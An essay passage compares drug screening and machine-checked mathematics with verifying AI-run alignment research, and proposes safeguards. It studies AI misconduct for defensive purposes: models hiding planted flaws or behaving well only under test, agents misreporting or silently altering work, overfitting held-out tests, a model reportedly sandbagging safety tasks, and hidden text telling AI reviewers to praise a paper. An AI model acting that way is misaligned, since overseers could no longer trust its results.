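Pompliano (2007), in *Antibacterial discovery*, reported that genome sequencing had not yet put any new antibacterial drug into the industry's pipeline. He was at Merck by then, but he had helped write GlaxoSmithKline's account, so Pfizer's figures are better independent support. The 80% average suggests that screening usually finds a lead, and neither GlaxoSmithKline's record nor Pfizer's shows that it usually fails, although most leads never become medicines.

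### Eroom's law

The record of the whole industry is longer but harder to interpret. According to OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. Over the same period, screening, DNA sequencing and computer-aided design came into wide use or became far cheaper. In 2012 Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards to contrast it with Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips.

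Drug approvals stayed between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010, while spending per drug grew, and have roughly doubled since. Approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then rose modestly. Some of that rise comes from drugs for rare diseases, so the average new drug now has fewer potential patients.

Screening can't have started the decline, because Pfizer's automation project began only in 1984. If the decline was steady, output per dollar had already fallen about 20-fold by 1990. For two decades, much cheaper laboratory work failed to reverse the trend, but so much else changed that we can't tell from the figures whether things would have gone better or worse without screening.

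One of the biggest changes is the spread of generics, which are cheap copies of old drugs. They made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%, often at around a tenth of the original price. A new drug has to be better than an old one that costs very little, so companies have moved toward diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat. Doctors in the 1950s and 1960s could also experiment on patients in ways that would horrify people now. The measure has changed too, since an approval today is not the same as one in the 1960s.

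The OECD essay puts much of the blame on declining predictive validity, which had a large effect in Scannell and Bosley's model. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked in people. Once those drugs became cheap generics, companies had little reason to keep working on the same diseases, so their best tests fell out of use. That left companies with diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the tests are poor. A poor test can stay in use for decades, partly because it never leads to the drug that would make it unnecessary.

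This would also explain the rise after 2010. Genetic methods have made it easier to build good tests for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, and ivacaftor, approved in 2012 for patients with a known mutation, is consistent with this. But nobody measured the predictive validity of the industry's tests year by year, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, something similar could happen in alignment research. Agents would quickly fix the failures that good benchmarks measure, leaving those that nobody knows how to measure.

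### Arguments over screening itself

In *Drug Discovery News*, Dunlap summarises a harsher case against screening by the British researcher David Horrobin, who compared the number of compounds chemists made with the number of drugs that reached the market. The ratio was about 100 to 1 for four Nobel laureates at their most successful, 10,000 or more to 1 for most of the industry between 1960 and 1990, and well over a million to 1 for large companies after high-throughput screening arrived.

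The comparison is unfair to screening in two ways. It compares the best years of four exceptional scientists with the output of whole companies. It also counts compounds rather than money, so the ratio would rise whenever compounds became cheaper to make and test, even if the cost of finding a drug stayed the same. Eroom's law is better evidence because it is based on spending.

Stephan Heyse, who headed Genedata's screening software business, told Dunlap that newer screens record more about each compound, including signs of toxicity, so a weak hit that looks safe may be more useful than a strong one. Genedata sold software for such screens, but his point agrees with the evidence that better tests can be more useful than extra ones. Heyse also said that laboratories can't always afford to repeat a screen before moving on.

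Large screens have produced medicines such as ivacaftor and ivosidenib, and patients would have been worse off if companies had abandoned the method. But a list of successful drugs can't show whether screening was the best use of the money, because it omits the failed screens and the other research that the same budget could have funded.

### AI-designed drugs

AI has now made molecules cheaper to design as well as to test. In another OECD essay, Szalay writes that reducing the failure rate of every step by a fifth, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. The gain is largest at steps that usually fail. If a step fails 60% of the time, cutting that rate by a fifth raises its success rate from 40% to 52%, and the company needs fewer candidates at every earlier step to produce one drug. The earliest phases are the only ones where running fewer experiments is more useful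 than reducing failures.

Much of the effort goes into finding ligands, which are molecules that bind to a target. This is an easier problem than finding a drug, and *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, distinguishes between the two. A search for ligands considers only some of the properties that a drug needs. The docking searches through billions of molecules were searches for ligands.

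Companies also have a financial reason to favour chemistry over better tests. They can patent a new molecule, but the benefits of a better disease model soon spread to competitors. The OECD essay on Eroom's law notes that around 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, based on laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

Early trial results for AI-discovered molecules are consistent with this. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by the consulting firm BCG, which found that 80–90% of these molecules passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate a drug and how their bodies process it. In Phase 2, which tests whether the drug works, about 40% passed, similar to the rate for other drugs.

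If 85% of these molecules pass Phase 1 and 40% of those pass Phase 2, about 34% would pass both. Even a perfect record in Phase 1 would raise that only to 40%. The sample was small, and newer molecules may do better. BCG's analysts rightly saw the Phase 1 results as progress, but so far there is no sign that AI has become better at predicting which drugs will help patients. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, the Axios reporters Primack and Rychlewski (September 2026) were still waiting for results to match the rhetoric.

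More candidates also mean more competition for trial sites and eligible patients, whose numbers don't grow with funding. Pearlman reports that the investor Bruce Booth counted more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets. Booth expects the crowding to lower the industry's productivity for three to five years before it improves, although patients may benefit if the best drug in a crowded field wins.

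### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics has a much better way to check results than a clinical trial. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model about progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and making smaller corrections in the rest. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, expected people to find more errors.

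Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, or 0.4%, but this is not an error rate, because few people could have read the others in a day. OpenAI did publish the number of attempts, which readers of AI research often lack. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the number as about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9%. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

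About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A checker like this avoids the problem that most hits in a large search are false. If it almost never accepts a bad proof, almost everything it accepts is correct, even when only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through, but such bugs are rare.

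People still have to confirm that the computer checked the right claim. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a careless version of the theorem is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so people would discover the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is a bigger problem, because it can have a valid proof.

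For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code from OpenAI, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though a reader might assume it does. For one paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Xena expects the results to survive further tests, but says that for many of the papers nobody has done them yet.

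Even reading a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in its statement, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most difficult definitions. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of machine-checked research, likewise warns that people must check that each formal statement matches the original.

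The part that needs a human reader may be small. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examined an August release of ten machine-checked results and found that 0.263% of the material needed expert reading, which nobody had done. The paper argues that the supply of claims and the supply of readers used to grow together, because producing proofs required people who could also read them, and that AI has broken this link.

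DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further in *The Industrialization of Noise* and call the OpenAI release industrial pollution. They argue that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after mathematicians have read, criticised and reused it, and that so many manuscripts will overwhelm mathematicians' limited attention. This is a fair worry about understanding and about the papers without Lean code. It is a weaker objection to computer-checked results, because a proof can be correct before anyone has understood it.

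AI may also help people check papers for errors. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports that many mathematicians now run drafts through an AI model before posting them. In a sample of 656 papers from before August 2026, 5.95% (about 39) had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking. Among 137 papers from August and September, 1.46% (two) did. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the papers' writers and the people who looked for errors used similar AI models, both would also tend to miss the same mistakes.

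### Why alignment has no proof checker

A reader can check a proof from the text alone, because the rules are fixed and each step either follows from earlier ones or doesn't. A claim that a training method makes a model more honest can't be checked this way, because it covers the model's behaviour in situations that nobody has listed. An experiment can sample some of those situations, but passing those tests doesn't logically imply that the model will be more honest in the others.

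Computers can rerun an alignment experiment's code, recompute its scores and confirm that the paper matches the logs. These checks would have caught many of the problems that Zhang and colleagues found in papers by research agents. But computers can't confirm that an honesty benchmark measures honesty, or that the model didn't detect that it was being tested.

Mathematicians face a similar problem when they check whether a formal statement means what they intended. But they can settle it by reading the definitions, and they largely agree on what the theorem should say. Alignment researchers have no agreed formal definition of a safe model against which to check their benchmarks.

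Some alignment research is mathematical and could use Lean to check its proofs. For instance, Lean could check Kwa and colleagues' theorems about heavy-tailed errors. Before relying on those theorems, a research team would also need to know whether a real benchmark's errors are heavy-tailed, which Lean could not establish.

### How a backlog grows

If results arrive faster than people can check them, the backlog grows without limit. Mathematicians may already have this problem. *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) reports that the number of mathematics papers posted each month on arXiv, the main website for new research in the field, rose from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August. The number of qualified referees did not rise with it. If referees could handle January's total every month and submissions stayed at August's level, the backlog would grow by 2,267 papers a month.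 After a year it would exceed 27,000 papers, or almost seven months of work.

The same calculation can be done for alignment research. In the earlier example, 10,000 ideas gave 575 hits, 80 of them real. Suppose agents produce this many hits every week, and a team has 200 hours a week to check them. If a thorough check takes two hours, the team can check 100 hits a week, so the queue grows by 475 a week and reaches 24,700 after a year. If the team checks hits in the order they arrive, a hit that arrives then will wait almost five years.

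The team could instead give every hit a quick check of about 21 minutes. Suppose both kinds of check accept every real hit, but a thorough check accepts 5% of false hits and a quick check accepts 30%.

| Each week | Real hits accepted | False hits accepted | Share real | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough checks of 100 random hits | 14 | 4 | 76% | 24,700 |
| Quick checks of all 575 hits | 80 | 149 | 35% | None |

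Quick checking finds more real improvements, but almost two thirds of the results it accepts are false. Thorough checking gives a more reliable list but leaves 66 real improvements a week in the queue. The better choice depends on how people use the results. A false improvement does little harm if it only suggests the next experiment, but a great deal if it becomes part of the case for releasing a model.

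Standards can slip even when checking is easy. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to papers that do not exist. One paper in 2,828 had such a reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in early 2026. Anyone could have found these errors by looking up the references. AI reviewers would help with this work, but Retraction Watch also describes a paper with hidden text telling any AI reviewer to recommend it.

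More searching can even reduce how many good ideas a busy team confirms. In the example where later ideas were weaker, going from 10,000 to 100,000 ideas raised the number of real hits from 80 to 152 and the number of false ones to about 5,000. If the team still checks 100 hits a week at random, it will find about three real ones instead of 14. It could do better by checking the highest-scoring hits first, if the scores are a good guide.

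Delays begin before the team reaches its limit, because hits arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one checker and random arrivals, the average number of hits waiting or being checked is:

average number = load ÷ (1 − load)

Load is the rate at which hits arrive divided by the rate at which the checker can work. At 80% load, an average of four hits are waiting or being checked. That average rises to 19 at 95% load and to 99 at 99% load. At 100% or more, there is no stable average.

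Hiring more people helps only for a while if the agents' output keeps growing. A team that can check 100 hits a week and receives 50 has time to spare. If the number of hits doubles every year, the team will reach its limit in a year, and doubling its size will give it one more year.

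## Safeguards for automated safety research

Screening laboratories run their checks in a fixed order, some of them before testing the first compound. An alignment team could do the same with research agents, in seven steps. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but the full sequence is still a proposal.

| Step | Practice in drug screening | Tried with AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
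| 1. Check the benchmark on models with known flaws | Control wells, sets of nuisance compounds | Partly; the Z′ calculation is a proposal |
| 2. Hide methods that cannot work among the real ones | Wells with solvent only | Partly; doing it in an alignment search is a proposal |
| 3. Log every run and freeze the plan | Hit threshold chosen in advance | Yes |
| 4. Limit what agents learn from the held-out test | None, because compounds do not learn from scores | Yes, on ordinary machine-learning tasks |
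| 5. Confirm with new seeds, another test and another model | Repeat tests, orthogonal tests, animal studies | Partly, for leading methods |
| 6. Have agents try to refute findings | Counter-screens | Yes, mostly outside alignment research |
| 7. Match the search to the capacity to check | Threshold set by how many hits chemists can follow up | No, a proposal |

### 1. Check the benchmark before the search

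A benchmark can include positive control models with a planted flaw and negative ones without it, just as a drug screen includes control wells. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models that could serve as positive controls. Each has one of 14 hidden flaws, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to admit it. All 56 showed their flaw more strongly than the original model did.

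A team could use such models to calculate a Z′ for its benchmark. Suppose several sycophantic models cave to the user on an average of 70% of the items, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and several clean models cave on an average of 20%, with a standard deviation of 3. Then Z′ = 1 − 3 × (4 + 3) ÷ (70 − 20) = 0.58, which many laboratories would accept. If a milder flaw lowered the sycophantic models' average to 40%, Z′ would be −0.05, and the benchmark could not reliably distinguish flawed models from clean ones. The controls should therefore include models with mild flaws. The team should also train each control several times with different seeds, because scoring one model repeatedly would underestimate the variation.

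Some controls should be models designed to score as safe when they aren't useful or aren't safe, just as laboratories test a new assay with nuisance compounds, which are known to give false positives. One model could refuse every request, and another could behave well only when it recognises a test. If the benchmark rates either of them as safe, the team has found a flaw in the benchmark before the research agents could exploit it.

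Training the controls takes the most effort, though a team can reuse published ones. The main weakness is that the result depends on how researchers planted the flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator question each model and make ten guesses about its flaw. The investigator found the flaw in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58% with the best extra tool. With that tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their flaw from documents describing it. The tool helped little on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing.

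The same audit can also be good at finding one flaw and bad at finding another. When the investigator could read summaries of Petri conversations, it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. But it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a newer one would probably find more. A team would still need to plant many kinds of flaws, in several ways, before it could trust that a benchmark's results apply to natural flaws.

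### 2. Hide methods that cannot work

Wells that contain only solvent show how often an inactive sample passes the screen. The equivalent in an alignment search is a null method, meaning training that can't improve the behaviour, such as training on unrelated text. The team mixes null methods in with the real ones and doesn't tell the agents or the AI reviewers which ones they are.

In the running example of 10,000 ideas, about 3% of the unsound ones pass by chance, and these make up 295 of the 495 false hits. If the team adds 1,000 null methods, about 30 will pass, so it can estimate that about 300 of its real candidates passed by chance (95% interval roughly 200 to 430). This requires 10% more runs. With only 100 nulls, about three would pass and the interval would be about 60 to 850, too wide to be much use.

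Null methods like these would miss the other 200 false hits, which come from a flaw in the benchmark. Training on unrelated text doesn't exploit a benchmark that rewards refusal. To test whether later checks catch such artefacts, the team also needs decoys that exploit known flaws, such as a method that simply makes the model refuse more.

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compares 52 pairs of runs of the same agent that differed only in random seed. Three pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, close to the 2.6 expected by chance.

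They also planted improvements of known size to measure how often a test would detect them. For an agent built on a small Llama model, with four runs on each side of the comparison, one test detected a two-point improvement 28% of the time, a three-point improvement 65% of the time and a five-point improvement every time. An alignment team with a similar test should not send agents to look for two-point gains, because the test would miss most of them.

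### 3. Log every run and freeze the plan

Chen and colleagues froze each agent's proposal before training, just as drug screeners define a hit in advance. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a stricter version, used in a project where agents helped design, run and analyse the experiments. Before opening the random seeds, the researchers registered each plan and stored its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They tested every analysis script on positive and negative controls before running it on the results, and a program checked every reported number against the log. The checks caught two errors. A statistic included decisions it should have left out, and an agent had silently shortened the manuscript in its draft.

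The computing system, not the agent, should write the log. The team can then correct for the true number of trials, for example with the eBH rule that Madras and colleagues tested, although this means missing some true discoveries.

Researchers can easily store thousands of agent logs but don't have time to read them all. *RIDAR* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model searches agents' logs for breaches of research integrity and a second model verifies what it finds. The paper reports an average of 17.6 problems per run when agents did a whole research project, most commonly misreporting. In a second experiment, the system intervened while the agents were working, and fewer problems remained at the end. But the same model intervened and searched the logs for the final count, so both steps would miss problems that it can't recognise.

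Rules about evidence can help too. *ResearchLoop* (2026) required agents to link each claim to evidence and pass an audit. In a test with 16 tasks and three seeds per task, the rate of unsupported claims was about 5%, compared with about 13% with an ordinary prompt.

A frozen plan gives little protection if it is vague. A plan to "test whether the method improves honesty" would let the agent pick whichever honesty benchmark gave the best result. The plan has to name the benchmark, the number of seeds and the smallest improvement that will count.

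### 4. Limit what agents learn from the held-out test

Agents that receive enough scores from a held-out test can fit their methods to its items without seeing them. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) reports signs of this. Agents' strategies kept improving on the benchmarks they used during the search, but their gains on held-out benchmarks varied.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large the error can be. They generated records with 10,000 variables of random noise and gave each record a random label, so nothing could predict the labels with a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept variables that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the held-out data, then combined 500 of them. The combination appeared to be over 63% accurate on the held-out data.

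Their remedy is a reusable holdout, a program that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For each method submitted, it works as follows:

1. Score the method on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two scores are within a threshold, such as four points, return the training score.
3. If they are further apart, return the held-out score with a small random error, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
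4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The program also varies the threshold slightly at random. Suppose a method scores 80% on the training data and 78% on the held-out data. The agent receives 80%, which it could have calculated itself, and learns only that the two scores are close. If a later version scores 90% and 79%, the agent receives about 79% and learns that the gain on the training data didn't carry over to the held-out data. The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of the methods overfit.

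In the noise experiment, the reusable holdout correctly showed that the analyst had found nothing. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst still found a good predictor. These results show that the method can work in practice, but the formal guarantee does not cover them because the settings were lower than the proof requires.

The Ladder is a simpler method designed for leaderboards. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe these steps:

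1. Keep a record of the best score so far.
2. Score each new submission in private.
3. If it beats the record by more than a fixed step, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, show the old record again.

If the step is one point and the best score so far is 70%, a score of 70.6% is reported as 70%, and a score of 72.3% is reported as 72%. This would have hindered Wen and colleagues' agents, because most of the small changes they used to recover hidden labels would not have changed the published score. Another version sets the step automatically, based on how much the differences between submissions vary.

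Blum and Hardt attacked an ordinary leaderboard by submitting random answers, keeping those that happened to score well and taking a majority vote among them. The resulting leaderboard score was far above the true performance, while the Ladder's score was only slightly off. In the worst case, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 to 10,000 makes it ten times larger. With 4,000 test items, the same increase would raise the upper limit on the Ladder's error by only about 11%. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the ranking barely changed.

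The guarantee weakens if every agent has its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so nine agents with separate records would need about nine times as many items as one. A team of agents should therefore share one record.

Bertran, Roth and Wu tested an even stricter Ladder on Claude agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. The agents learned only whether a submission had beaten the record, not by how much. On all eight machine-learning tasks, they did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. The researchers think this worked because the agents were mostly choosing between strategies that differed greatly in quality. The missing detail might matter more when agents compare alignment methods that differ only slightly.

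The same study tested another check for overfitting. A fresh agent received the training data and a description of the winning method, at most 128 tokens long, but no access to the validation data. If it couldn't match the original result, the original had probably overfitted. The researchers pushed agents to overfit, and 38 of 102 saved models were badly overfitted. The check caught all 38 and wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

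None of these methods can reveal a flaw that the open and held-out tests share, such as a reward for refusal.

### 5. Confirm with new seeds, another test and another model

After a method has been rerun with new seeds and checked with an orthogonal test, replicating it on a different model family shows whether it depends on the quirks of one model. Agents often skip even the new seeds, and Ding and colleagues found that studies by agents commonly report a single seed as if it were representative, with no estimate of scatter.

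In the running example, 64 real hits, 200 artefacts and about 15 chance errors survive a repeat with new seeds. Suppose an orthogonal test keeps 80% of the real hits and removes 90% of the artefacts and 95% of the chance errors. About 51 real hits and 21 false ones would then remain.

The team then has to choose which hits to replicate in full. For each one, someone rebuilds the method from its description, applies it to another model family and audits the result. Suppose the team can do 20 full replications and picks the hits at random.

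| Where the 20 hits come from | Hits to choose from | Share real | Real hits among the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 575 | 14% | 3 |
| After new seeds | 279 | 23% | 5 |
| After new seeds and an orthogonal test | 72 | 71% | 14 |

The orthogonal test makes the most difference, but only if it is good at catching artefacts. If it caught half of them instead of 90%, about 100 artefacts would remain and only seven of the 20 replications would go to real hits. The team should use the decoys from step 2 to measure the share of artefacts it catches.

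The order of the two less demanding tests affects the total resources needed but not the final list, provided their errors are independent. Running the new-seed repeats first takes 575 repeats and 279 orthogonal tests, while running the orthogonal tests first takes 575 orthogonal tests and about 99 repeats. Starting with the repeats therefore uses fewer resources if an orthogonal test needs more than about 1.6 times as much as a repeat.

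An orthogonal test stops being independent once agents can optimise against it, as happened when Petri became the assay in the experiment on Claude Opus 4.8. A failure on another model family is also hard to interpret, because the method may work, but only on the first family. A developer who cares about one production model should include that model in the replication.

### 6. Have agents try to refute findings

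Agents can try to refute a claim as easily as they can produce analyses that support it. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak propose that no result should count as complete until it includes the best attempt to prove it false.

In one experiment, two agents analyzed the same American health survey, and both were told to use only defensible methods. One was told to find a link between higher vitamin D and less depression, and got a p-value of 0.0006. The other was told to find no link, and got a p-value of 0.855. This also exposes a weakness in using agents to refute findings, because an agent told to refute a true finding may be able to find an analysis in which the effect disappears. A refutation should count only if the agent chose its test in advance, and the team should measure how often its refuting agents reject findings known to be true.

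*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this called POPPER. One agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis, seeing only the names and descriptions of the available data. A checker rejects irrelevant tests. Another agent runs the test and reports a p-value, which POPPER converts to an e-value and multiplies by the e-values from earlier tests. POPPER accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10.

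One example tested the hypothesis that a gene called ZAP70 regulates an immune signal. The first test found nothing, and the product fell to 0.5. The second test raised it to 2.7, the third produced no p-value, and the fourth raised it to 31.

Huang and colleagues shuffled the data to create hypotheses that were certainly false. POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of these, in line with its 10% target, and about 60% of the true ones. Nine human experts had similar rates on one set of hypotheses but took almost ten times as long. Without the relevance checker, POPPER accepted about a third of the false hypotheses in two of the three sets. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, it accepted 78% of them in one set. The models are old, but the results show that the statistical rule works only if the agents choose sensible tests.

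POPPER tests the null hypothesis that there is no effect, so an artefact could pass every test. To refute an alignment result, an agent would also have to propose another explanation, such as the model refusing more often or recognising the test, and look for evidence of it.

Agents can also check whether a paper's claims agree with its own data. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, which turns a claim into a small program. If a paper claims that one method beats another on four datasets, the program compares the two methods' results on each dataset. The researchers planted 553 errors in tables of results. ARATest caught all of them, while two AI judges caught 342 and 319. It also raised no false alarms on 19 correct tables, though with so few tables, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

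ARATest could test only 54 of the 243 claims in a collection of 33 research projects, even though He and colleagues had designed it with those claims in mind. It gave a clear result for 40 of the 54, of which 32 held and eight did not. Two of the eight came from published papers whose text contradicted a table, and the papers' authors confirmed the errors. To get new evidence, the researchers had an agent rerun the code behind two other papers, for example with new random seeds. The claims held in four of six tests, and the other two tests were inconclusive under rules fixed beforehand.

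A refuting agent may also not try hard. The blog post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) notes that OpenAI caught its GPT-6 Astra model deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. A team can partly guard against this by planting errors and measuring how many the agent finds, but an agent that recognised the planted errors could report only those.

### 7. Match the search to the capacity to check

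In the running example, 10,000 ideas yield 72 candidates for 20 full replication places. At the same rate, about 2,800 ideas would fill those places.

The team could then use the other 7,200 runs to train each idea three or four times, which would make the scores less noisy, or to develop a better orthogonal test. If agents try their most promising ideas first, a smaller search would also have a higher base rate. However, the team would give up the chance of finding something exceptional among the ideas it never tests.

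The team could instead test all 10,000 ideas and replicate only the highest scorers, but rare flaws in the benchmark may have produced those scores. A small pilot that replicates some hits from the top of the list and some from the middle would help the team decide.

The team also has to protect its capacity to check discoveries, and not shorten replications to clear a backlog. Agents could do some of the replications, but they may share blind spots with the agents that made the discoveries. frmsaul expects that giving agents the tasks with measurable results will free people to design new measures and interpret surprising findings. That would increase the capacity to check only if developers kept those people on that work.

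### Strict checks and lost ideas

These steps discard some good ideas, which is one objection to them. In the running example, the repeat and the orthogonal test reject 29 of the 80 sound ideas that pass the first test.

However, a team that skipped the repeat and the orthogonal test could still run only 20 replications. Seventeen would go to false hits, so the team would confirm at most three sound ideas, compared with up to 14 if it used both tests. Most of the 29 rejected ideas would have gone unrecognised anyway. The objection is stronger when full replication takes so few resources that the team could replicate every hit, because the tests would then reject good ideas for little benefit.

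It is also stronger if the checks always reject the same kind of idea. A method that works only on large models would fail the first step of any project that screens on small ones, however many seeds the team used. Replicating a random sample of rejected hits could reveal this bias, but slowly. The two later tests reject 503 hits, of which 29 are real, so a team that replicated two a week would find a real one about every nine weeks.

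The team can check the screen more quickly by planting methods known to work, then seeing how many pass and which test rejects the others. If methods for large models keep failing, the team can screen those on a larger model. The log also keeps rejected ideas, so agents can return to them when a better test exists. In the meantime, agents can still build on unconfirmed ideas in their own experiments, as long as those ideas don't count as evidence in the overall safety assessment.
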